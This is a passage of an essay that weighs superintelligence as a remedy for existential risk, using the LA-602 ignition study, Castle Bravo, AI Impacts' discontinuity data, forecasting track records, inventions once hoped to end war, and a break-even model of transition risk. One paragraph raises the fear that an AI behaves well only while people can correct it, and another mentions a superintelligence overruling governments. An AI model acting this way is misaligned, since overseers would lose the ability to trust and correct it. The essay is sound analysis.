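The molecular assembler never had a precursor like the Wrights' gliders. The gliders were useless for transport, but they flew by the same principles as the aeroplane, and the Wrights used measurements from each one to design the next. Moving a single atom with a microscope tip is a start, but it doesn't show how an assembler would cope with friction, impurities and errors over billions of steps.

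### Two forecasts made before a test

People can know that a machine will work without knowing whether it is safe. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Hans Bethe checked the calculation, found unjustified assumptions in it, and judged a runaway reaction extremely unlikely.

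The best-known version of the argument is LA-602, a report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. It dates from August 1946, more than a year after the first test, so it may not match exactly what the physicists relied on in 1945. Fusion can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. Hot electrons radiate energy away, and the air is transparent enough for most of it to escape. The report divides the losses by the gains to get a safety factor. While this stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

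Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. They gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10^-24 square centimetres) and assumed that every hit caused fusion. Experimenters who fired neutrons at nitrogen had found target areas of only about an eighth of a barn, even at the peaks. The three also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, the most they thought possible, and that all of it stayed where it was produced. Even so, energy losses always exceeded gains. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* shows that the safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, fell to a minimum of about 1.6 as the temperature rose. But that minimum came at around 100 billion degrees, far beyond what any bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough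 volume of air.

The conclusion held, though the paper left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. It recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experiments. Teller had written in 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test, because the physicists were relying on longer extrapolations then. Another post at Nuclear Secrecy describes a 1979 study that ruled out ignition altogether. Setting the oceans alight would require twenty times as much heavy hydrogen in the water and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

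Eight years after LA-602, weapon designers at the same laboratory underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, the bomb yielded 15 megatons. They had expected 6, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, and Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation.

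Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that the explanation given in most accounts is false. In those accounts, the designers thought that lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, would do nothing, when in fact it produced extra fuel for the explosion. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) repeats this explanation in *Which Future?*, an essay about superintelligence, and is glad that the physicists got lithium wrong and nitrogen right. The explanation looked convincing because Los Alamos physicists did know little about lithium-7. Their estimate of how readily it makes tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But in modern computer models of the bomb run at Los Alamos, lithium-7 contributed little to the explosion, and a separate check at the Livermore laboratory gave the same result. Bates and Chadwick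 suspect an error in how the designers modelled materials under extreme pressure, and think that nobody may ever learn the real reason.

This makes Castle Bravo more worrying than if the cause had been one overlooked reaction, which a more careful team might have caught. Experts who understood the basic mechanism and had already exploded a larger hydrogen device underestimated Bravo's yield by a factor of 2.5, and for decades many people, including some at Los Alamos, accepted a wrong explanation for the error.

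The atmosphere calculation in LA-602 was probably not just lucky, even though its smallest safety factor, 1.6, was less than Bravo's error of 2.5. The Bravo team wanted the most likely yield, and a best estimate can easily turn out too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to know whether the reaction could possibly spread, so they deliberately made their assumptions worse than they believed. An argument built that way can still hold despite an error as large as Bravo's. If nitrogen's real target area was close to the eighth of a barn that experimenters had found with neutrons, the true safety factor was more than ten times the one they reported.

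### What superintelligence has in common with these cases

People who judged a technology accurately before it existed knew how it would work, could measure the quantities that mattered, and could test parts or small versions of it. In 1934, Szilard had none of these in a usable form. A benevolent superintelligence's ability and its aims differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| | Known mechanism | Measurable quantities | Small experiments |
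|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1934 | Only if a suitable element existed | None | None that worked |
| Atomic bomb, 1941 | Yes | Yes, with one important guess | Parts only |
| Aeroplane, autumn 1903 | Yes | Yes | Gliders and wind tunnel |
| Assembler, since 1992 | Calculated but disputed | Some | Not of the whole process |
| Superintelligence: ability | Partly | Yes, by testing | Yes, existing AI systems |
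| Superintelligence: benevolence | No | No agreed measure | On weaker systems only |

Engineers know from experience that larger training runs tend to produce more capable systems, and they can test what those systems do. But they have no full theory of why this works or where it stops, so superintelligence is less certain than powered flight was in the autumn of 1903. It still has far more evidence behind it than the bomb had in 1934, when Szilard filed his patent, because working AI systems already exist. People could reasonably have called the bomb a fairy tale then, and could once have said the same of superintelligence, but the evidence from AI is now too strong for that.

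The last entry in the table matters most for judging benevolence. People can study the aims of weaker AI systems, but how much this tells them about a superintelligence depends on whether aims change smoothly or abruptly as systems become more capable. A glider's behaviour changes smoothly with its size and speed, so a small glider is a good guide to a large one. Uranium-235 changes abruptly with mass. Lumps of five, ten and twenty kilograms don't sustain a chain reaction, but a lump of fifty kilograms can. Someone who had tested only the smaller lumps and knew no physics would expect the largest to behave the same way. Physicists could calculate where the change would come because they had measured how many neutrons each fission releases.

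Some AI researchers expect a system's aims to change gradually as it becomes more able, in which case tests on today's systems are very informative. Others fear that a machine will behave well only while people can correct it. There would then be a threshold, and good results below it would be weak evidence of how machines behave above it. Nobody has a measurement comparable to the neutron count that would show which view is right.

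Defenders of the remedy claim would like an argument like LA-602's, showing that a superintelligence would be safe even on the worst plausible assumptions. The physicists could make such an argument because they knew the size of a nucleus, the most energy a reaction could release, and the few elements that air contains. Nobody has a comparable limit on how far a machine's aims could differ from what its makers intended, or a complete list of the ways it could do harm. Without those, even a careful assessor can only make a best estimate, as the Castle Bravo team did.

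### The examples people remember

Websites such as Pessimists Archive collect examples of sceptics who were wrong, and the stories of Rutherford and Newcomb are often repeated. These collections are mostly accurate, but like Lin and Allhoff's list they include only technologies that succeeded. People who correctly doubted a machine that nobody ever built are seldom quoted. The bomb and the aeroplane are famous because they worked, so they can show how a sound case develops over time but not how often ideas that look like Szilard's succeed.

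People also remember each story selectively. They remember that Szilard thought of the chain reaction but forget that the carbon and beryllium scheme in his patent could not have worked. They quote Rutherford's "moonshine" remark without mentioning the proton beam he was discussing, and they leave out Newcomb's guess that people would one day fly between continents.

A disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, whereas the error at Castle Bravo was small enough that people survived to report it. If the nitrogen calculation had been wrong, nobody would be alive to cite it, so every surviving civilisation will find that it has never ignited its atmosphere, however great the risk was. One of Wellerstein's readers makes this point in the comments and concludes that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. LA-602 deserves trust because its assumptions were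 harsh and later physicists checked them.

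## How often forecasts and promises about new technology came true

Three famous cases, the bomb, the aeroplane and the assembler, can't show how often ideas for new technology succeed. That requires counting many cases, including forgotten ones. Defenders of the remedy claim often expect superintelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. They also forecast what it will do decades ahead and promise that it will remove dangers. People have made similar claims about many earlier technologies, and we can count how often those claims came true.

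### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one for their success rate, called the base rate, to guide a forecast. If 12 of the last 40 road tunnels in a country opened on time, the base rate is 30%, and someone who knows nothing special about the next tunnel should start from there. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call this the outside view. It needs no theory of tunnelling, and it leaves less room for wishful thinking than a builder's account of why the next tunnel will go well.

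But the next tunnel also belongs to smaller classes. Perhaps only 1 of the 5 tunnels under rivers opened on time (20%), while the firm that won the contract finished 6 of its last 8 on time (75%). A smaller class contains more similar cases but fewer of them, so luck affects its rate more. No statistical rule determines the right class, so the forecaster has to know enough about tunnels to decide what makes them late.

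### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts (2015) began collecting cases of sudden technological progress to find out how likely AI is to progress suddenly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures each jump by how many years early it came. A jump counts as large if a single advance brought at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if both the earlier trend and the break from it are clear.

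Nuclear weapons show how the measure works. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives rose from half that of the same weight of TNT to twice that of TNT, a fourfold gain. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If explosives had kept growing by the same percentage each year, then

years gained = 1,000 × ln(4,500 / 2) / ln(4) = about 5,600

AI Impacts, using more detailed data, puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Extending the old trend as a straight line gives about three million years. Both figures are so large that the bomb counts as a jump either way.

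The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. How far ahead of its time it was depends on the trend used for comparison. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it about 400 years ahead of a steady trend, using British warships as a stand-in for ships in general. But the warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size by the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes did not keep following the curve, and it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*.

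Grace and her colleagues examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them (32%). Ten events caused these jumps, including the bomb, the *Great Eastern*, an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile.

The 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They offered payments for suggestions and mostly studied trends that looked promising, so AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled to find jumps. Sempere judged that 12 of them (24%) had made a big jump, and guessed that about 4 (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These were quick judgements based mostly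 on encyclopedia entries, and Sempere admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them.

The choice of reference class matters even within AI Impacts' data. The group sorted its trends by what they measured, and the share with at least one large jump, robust or not, varied widely between categories.

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a large jump | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
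| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| A technical feature, such as a superconductor's temperature | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| All trends | 38 | 15 | 39% |

Superintelligence could fit in more than one row of the table. The ability to do nearly every kind of intellectual work seems like a measure of how well a product does its main job, and none of the six trends of that kind jumped. A single skill, such as speed at finding proofs, seems more like a feature, and most of the feature trends did jump. Even if the true rate of jumps in main-job measures were 30%, there would be a 12% chance of finding none in six trends, so this result doesn't show that such jumps never happen.

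A sudden improvement in one feature of a technology may also do little good. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month. A sudden superintelligence might likewise bring slow benefits. But a technology that improves smoothly can do a great deal of good. Penicillin caused no measurable sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, because they were already falling fast and the older drug also worked, though it was horrible to take.

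Some jumps come from steady progress that crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best liners. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets improve could have forecast the similar jump from intercontinental missiles. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a data point four years ahead of the trend stands out. Steady progress of this kind could still bring a sudden change if AI became good enough to replace AI researchers.

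A commenter on Sempere's post made a stronger objection, that almost anything looks continuous if a historian digs up enough data afterwards. European ships improved gradually, but the Aztecs did not experience them that way. This is a fair warning about what the study measures, because a government unaware of gradual progress can be as unprepared as one facing a real jump. Gradual progress still matters to the makers of a superintelligence because it gives them weaker systems to test on.

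Sempere suggests about a 10% chance that a given technology will ever make a large, robust jump. He raises this to 30% for AI but admits that the adjustment has no principled basis. AI Impacts found the arguments that human-level AI is unusually prone to jumps unconvincing, though "not decisively so". On this evidence, a sudden arrival is less likely than a gradual one but still plausible.

### The record of long-range forecasts

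Most collections of old forecasts are biased, because people save the brilliant and the ridiculous ones. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted forecasters who were not famous for being right. He asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and reported on the work in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, 475 files in all, and scored hundreds of the predictions it found there for accuracy and difficulty. Difficulty ranged from repeating what people already knew to predicting something with no trend behind it.

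Asimov got about half of his predictions right, and Karnofsky was impressed because many were detailed and far from obvious. Clarke was right about as often, but his correct predictions were less impressive. Heinlein was right about 35% of the time, and some of his successes were safe predictions, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered colds, cancer and tooth decay, so one of the two was bound to be right.

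Karnofsky concludes that the record is good enough to take long-range forecasts of AI seriously, especially since modern forecasters put in more work. That reading is generous, because nobody knows how often a sensible person would have been right by guessing, and none of the three writers gave probabilities.

Luu is much harsher in *Futurist predictions*, which scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found them right 10% of the time at best. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. An admirer had counted Kurzweil as right or nearly right on 127 of 147 predictions (86%), and Luu's 7% comes from the same list that the admirer cited. Given so large a disagreement, a hit rate depends as much on the scorer as on the forecaster.

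Luu found that poor forecasters tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything and seldom examined their past mistakes. Many also treated a favourite technology as a cure for any problem they could imagine. The engineer Jacque Fresco, for example, expected computers to solve almost everything. The better forecasters knew a subject deeply and learned from their errors. Luu picked them from memory, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the warning against treating one technology as a cure for everything still applies to the claim that superintelligence would remedy existential risk. Defenders of that claim repeat Fresco's reasoning if they say superintelligence will solve every problem, but not if they explain how it would shorten vaccine trials.

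Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from any of them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, which is false if they meant one vaccine against everything but roughly true if they meant that most people would have several vaccines. Other forecasts were precise, such as one from 1980 that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, when it was actually about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, so a simple projection would probably have done nearly as well, and most studies include no such comparison. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and often had little reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts.

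The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his study of political experts. Their accuracy fell towards chance on forecasts about five years ahead, though Muehlhauser found the fall smaller than people usually suggest. Tetlock asked about subjects such as elections and defence spending, so it isn't clear how far his results apply to new technology. The record Muehlhauser complains about is too poor to show either that long-range forecasts succeed or that they are hopeless.

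### Forecasts of AI

Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as the 1950s. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more, and forecasters were especially likely to choose dates 16 to 25 years ahead. A date in that range is near enough to make the work sound important but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

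Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost the same predictions, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so they counted Kurzweil and four others as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from people working on general AI gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The preference for convenient dates remained, but it was much stronger in some groups than in others.

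The wide spread of predictions means that many of them must be wrong, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that they may still be useful taken together. If ten people guess the weight of an ox and their guesses range from 200 to 1,000 kilograms, most are badly wrong, but the middle guess may be close.

Armstrong and Sotala also explain why it is hard to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Experts do best when they get quick feedback, but forecasters had none because no human-level AI had been built. People can often predict how long hard work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala's example is that mathematicians seldom tried to predict when the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, would be solved.

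In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked roughly 550 people when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Only 31% of those invited replied. The response rate was 65% at a conference for people who wanted to build general AI and 10% among members of a Greek association of AI researchers, so enthusiasts probably had too much influence on the result.

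Respondents also estimated how such machines would affect humanity in the long run. On average, they gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 18% to an existential catastrophe. The average for catastrophe was 8% among the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI researchers and 24% among the general-AI conference attendees. No question covered how much a superintelligence would lower other existential risks, so the survey gives the remedy claim almost no direct support. It is useful today mainly as a record of what people believed before systems such as ChatGPT.

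Since then, forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt held a contest for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they badly underestimated how well AI would do on two difficult tests, and forecasters in a follow-up contest for 2023 made the same mistake.

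The largest check on such forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four tests, and specialists had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four tests, but these errors are not independent, because the same rapid progress in language models lay behind all four results.

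The same people were too optimistic about technology meant to slow climate change. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Carbon removal needs machinery, energy and funding, while an AI system can improve its test score without new factories. The case for superintelligence as a remedy depends on both kinds of progress. Forecasters may therefore be too pessimistic about when a superintelligence could design a universal vaccine, yet too optimistic about when people would receive it.

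Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear connection with how worried they were about extinction by 2100. These scores are therefore little help in deciding whose estimate of existential risk to trust.

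Experts have begun to revise their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents forecast the length of software tasks, measured in human expert time, that AI could complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Yet the median expert still put artificial general intelligence at 2050, ten years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents had put their milestone. The newer survey used a different milestone, which requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

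Forecasters have recently underestimated what AI can do on defined tasks, but enthusiasts have often been too early in predicting when it would transform the world. Fifteen of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected had failed by 2012 because AI had not come in time, and Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast has also failed. A defender can reasonably use the recent underestimates to argue that superintelligence will arrive earlier, but they are not evidence that it will be benevolent, since no test in the tournament measured benevolence.

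### Inventions that people expected to remove a danger

Several inventors hoped that their work would reduce or end war. Richard Gatling patented his rapid-firing gun during the American Civil War. In an 1877 letter he wrote that he had wanted one soldier to do the work of a hundred, so that countries would need smaller armies and fewer men would die from battle or disease. He was not predicting the end of war, though people often say he was. The peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner recalled that Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, told her his factories might end war sooner than her congresses, because nations would disband their forces once two armies could destroy each other in a second. He was hoping for this from future weapons, not from dynamite, which was mostly used in mines and tunnels.

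Orville Wright wrote in 1917 that he and his brother had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible, because neither side could surprise an enemy that was watching from the air. According to a 1912 magazine interview, the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi had much the same hope for wireless. The First World War began in 1914, and armies used both aeroplanes and radio to fight it.

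Like the stories about Rutherford and Newcomb, these examples can't provide a base rate, and a list of successes would be just as easy to compile. In 1801 Edward Jenner predicted that his vaccine would wipe out smallpox. The disease killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before the last natural case in 1977. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in air. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch did so within about fifteen years, and billions of people now eat food grown with it. Germany also used their process to make explosives during the First World War.

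The World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, launched in 1955, was a partial success. It relied heavily on the insecticide DDT and freed many countries from the disease, but mosquitoes evolved resistance, money ran short, and the organisation gave up the worldwide goal in 1969.

The cases differ in how the danger responded. Smallpox had no animal host and did not evolve a way around the vaccine, while mosquitoes adapted to DDT over several years. Human enemies adapt fastest because they can buy the same gun. How a danger responds is a better guide than a count of successes, and it suggests different forecasts for different risks. An asteroid will not change course in response to a defence, so a superintelligence that helps deflect one resembles Jenner's vaccine. Someone who designs a pandemic can study the defences first, and a nuclear power can build more missiles, so those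 cases are closer to Gatling's gun.

Even smallpox eradication, the clearest success, took more than 170 years, although Jenner's vaccine worked from the start. Eradication also required freeze-dried vaccine, a simple needle, teams who traced each outbreak, and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union also produced smallpox as a weapon, including after natural cases had ended. A superintelligence might invent the vaccine and the needle within hours, but it would still need governments to let the teams in, unless it had the power to overrule them.

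Nuclear deterrence is the hardest case to judge, because it comes closest to what Nobel had in mind. Its defenders point out that the great powers fought two world wars in the thirty-one years up to 1945 and none in the eighty-one years since. The United States and the Soviet Union had many reasons to fight, but their leaders repeatedly backed down because they knew what a war would do. On this view, the bomb prevented war where the aeroplane had not, because it made victory impossible instead of just increasing the losses needed to achieve it.

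Critics offer other explanations for the long peace, including trade, alliances and the memory of the Second World War. Luck may also have played a part. If wars on that scale came at random, once every fifty years on average, the chance of eighty-one years without one would be e^(−81/50), or about 20%. That is low enough to suggest that something changed in 1945, but it doesn't prove it, or show that nuclear weapons were responsible.

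During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov persuaded a submarine captain who believed war had begun not to launch a nuclear torpedo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions, thought they would have been far riskier if the government had only had a day to make them.

Nuclear deterrence can make war rarer and still raise existential risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without nuclear weapons there would be two great wars a century, each with a 0.01% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 0.02% a century. If deterrence cuts the number of wars by 90% but each now has a 5% chance of ending civilisation, the risk is 0.2 × 5%, or 1%, which is fifty times higher. A remedy that is itself dangerous therefore has to do more than reduce the problem it was built to solve.

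### Whether superintelligence belongs to any of these classes

A defender can reply that inventions like guns, vaccines and fertiliser do nothing until someone uses them, whereas a superintelligence could notice a danger, work out what to do and do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even less capable AI would differ from past inventions, because it could replace human researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast.

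Suppose human researchers provide 100 units of work, growing by 4% a year, and AI provides one unit, growing tenfold a year. The total is 101 at the start, 114 after one year, 208 after two and 1,112 after three. Each part grows at a constant rate, but the total grows by 13% in the first year and more than fivefold in the third. Because of this effect, the paper predicts a century of technological progress in less than ten years, though less in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow. Sempere similarly notes that base rates for jumps may hold only while humans do the research.

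Sceptics can answer that enthusiasts nearly always say their case is different. Kaku opened a 1997 book by explaining why other people's predictions had failed and why his, based on interviews with more than 150 scientists, would do better. Luu gave him a score of 3%. The physicist Gerard O'Neill tried to correct for earlier futurists' mistakes, and Luu thought little of his predictions either. Failed forecasters claim to be exceptions so often that the claim should persuade nobody by itself. But exceptions do exist, and anyone who had dismissed the atomic bomb in 1944 because explosives had improved only fourfold in a thousand years would have been wrong by a factor of more than two thousand.

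A difference from earlier cases should count only if it affects why those cases turned out as they did. The atomic bomb met this test because earlier explosives all drew on chemical energy and the bomb did not. If futurists fail because they expect too much from a few favourite technologies, Kaku's interviews would not be a relevant difference.

The three records apply to superintelligence to different degrees. If most trends are smooth because people add one small improvement at a time, machines that do research could change that. But long-range forecasts fail because forecasters are vague, rarely get feedback and cannot foresee new ideas. Forecasts about superintelligence come from the same kind of people working under the same conditions, so the poor record of forecasting applies to them in full.

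The difference matters most for inventions promised as remedies. Gatling's gun could not end war because it fired for whoever turned the crank. A benevolent superintelligence could refuse to help an aggressor, which removes the main reason such weapons failed to bring peace. This advantage comes from the machine's benevolence rather than its intelligence. It also requires that no rival own a similar machine that will obey, since otherwise both sides would be in the same position as they were with the gun.

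A machine that acts for itself can also go wrong in a way a gun cannot, so its record should be compared with that of other remedies that act for themselves. Australia tried two such remedies within ten years. In the 1920s, scientists imported a South American moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun huge areas of farmland. They first checked that the caterpillars would starve rather than eat crops. Within about a decade, the moth had destroyed most of the cactus. In 1935, other scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads left most of the beetles alone, ate many other things, and have been spreading across the country ever since.

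Animals do not reason, so the comparison is loose and gives no usable percentage. It does show why the moth was a better choice than the toad. The scientists could find out what a caterpillar wanted to eat by putting it in a cage with a cabbage, because a caterpillar does not know it is being tested.

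## Comparing the risk of building superintelligence with the risk of waiting

The remedy claim assumes that creating a benevolent superintelligence is less dangerous than doing without it. If that is false, superintelligence might not be worth building even if it would remove most other dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the decision to heart surgery. A patient with diseased arteries runs a small risk of dying every day, and the risk adds up. Surgery carries a much larger risk on a single day, but if it goes well, the patient gains years of better health. Other writers have used Russian roulette as the comparison. Bostrom prefers surgery because refusing it, unlike refusing to play Russian roulette, leaves a person in danger.

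### State risks and step risks

*Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, distinguishes state risks, which grow with the time people are exposed to them, from step risks, which come from making a change. Asteroids are a state risk, because doubling the years without a defence roughly doubles the chance of a collision. The possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere was a step risk, because it depended on the test itself and not on how much time passed. Background risk and residual risk, the yearly dangers before and after a benevolent superintelligence exists, are state risks, while transition risk, the danger of creating it, is a step risk.

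Hurrying reduces a state risk because it shortens the time people are exposed to it. It does not make a step safer, and it usually leaves less time to prepare. A step can also lead into a more dangerous state. The first atomic test did not ignite the atmosphere, but people have lived with the possibility of nuclear war ever since.

Some dangers come with new knowledge, no matter when people gain it. Suppose a superintelligence does a century's worth of biology research in ten years. Humanity would face only ten years of asteroid risk, but all of the new pathogens from a century of research, with a tenth of the time to prepare for each one. A superintelligence could remove such a danger only by speeding up defences more than weapons, or by stopping people from making the weapons.

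### The break-even transition risk

Let *r* be the yearly background risk, *s* the yearly residual risk, *t* the transition risk, and *T* the number of years under consideration. Humanity gets through one year without superintelligence with probability 1 − *r*, so

chance of avoiding catastrophe if nobody ever builds it = (1 − *r*)^*T*

chance of avoiding catastrophe if someone builds it now = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *s*)^*T*

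Building now is safer if the second figure is larger than the first. Dividing both by (1 − *s*)^*T* gives the highest transition risk worth accepting:

break-even *t* = 1 − ((1 − *r*) / (1 − *s*))^*T*

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.1% a year and that a benevolent superintelligence would cut it to 0.01%. The break-even transition risk is then about 8.6% over 100 years and 59% over 1,000 years. If the transition risk is 10%, building now gives an 89.1% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100 years, compared with 90.5% for never building. People who look a century ahead should therefore refuse that risk, while people who look a thousand years ahead should accept it, even though both groups agree about every danger.

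The same formula shows how long humanity would have to wait before building now became the safer choice overall.

| Transition risk | Years if *r* = 0.1% and *s* = 0.01% | Years if *r* = 0.01% and *s* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 112 |
| 10% | 117 | 1,170 |
| 50% | 770 | 7,700 |
| 95% | 3,330 | 33,300 |

The last row is not far-fetched, since Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. If background risk never falls, humanity is bound to perish eventually, so almost any gamble is worth taking over a long enough period. That conclusion is suspect because it assumes that people will face the same yearly danger for thousands of years without finding another way to reduce it. It also compares building now with never building, although people who wait could still build later.

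### When waiting pays

Waiting ten years in this example exposes humanity to ten more years at 0.1% instead of 0.01%, which costs about 0.9 percentage points. If the transition risk is 10% today, waiting pays within the century as long as it brings that risk below

1 − 0.9 × (0.9999 / 0.999)^10 = about 9.2%

Safety researchers would therefore have to remove only about a twelfth of the danger in ten years. If they cut it by a tenth every year, waiting would keep improving humanity's odds until the transition risk had fallen to about 0.9%, which would take 23 years. Humanity's chance of getting through the century would then be 96.1%, well above the figures for building now and for never building. In this example, superintelligence reduces existential risk overall, but building it immediately is still the worst of the three choices, so someone can accept the remedy claim and reject Good's demand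 for early construction.

The calculation assumes a single decision-maker, but real developers have rivals. Suppose a careful company could cut the risk from 10% to 6% by waiting, but waiting creates a 20% chance that a careless rival, whose machine carries a 30% risk, finishes first. The average risk after waiting is then 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10.8%, which is higher than the 10% risk of not waiting. An agreement that also bound the rival would restore the case for waiting.

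### Which numbers anyone could measure

Astronomers can measure a small part of *r*. A kilometre-wide asteroid hits Earth once every 500,000 years on average, which is a yearly chance of 0.0002%, a five-hundredth of the figure used above. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, reports that Toby Ord puts all natural existential risks together at one in 10,000 for the next century and climate change at one in 1,000, but total existential risk at one in six. Nearly all of Ord's total therefore comes from dangers that have no useful record. No nuclear war has ended civilisation in the 81 years since 1945. If the yearly chance of such a war were 0.1%, the chance of 81 years without one would be 92%, and if it were 1%, the chance would still be 44%, so we can't tell from the record which yearly chance is right.

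The 0.1% figure has a precedent in the Stern Review of the economics of climate change. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, the review assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. Ng's view corresponds to the right-hand column of the table. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should use a rate below their midpoint of 0.055% for the distant future. Over 5,000 years, humanity would have a 0.7% chance of surviving at Stern's rate and a 61% chance at Ng's. The average, 31%, is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of 0.024%, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

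Ord's estimates allow a more direct comparison. Torres reports that Ord gives unaligned AI about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. If the total is one in six and AI's part is independent of the rest, the other dangers come to

1 − (5/6) / (9/10) = about 7.4%

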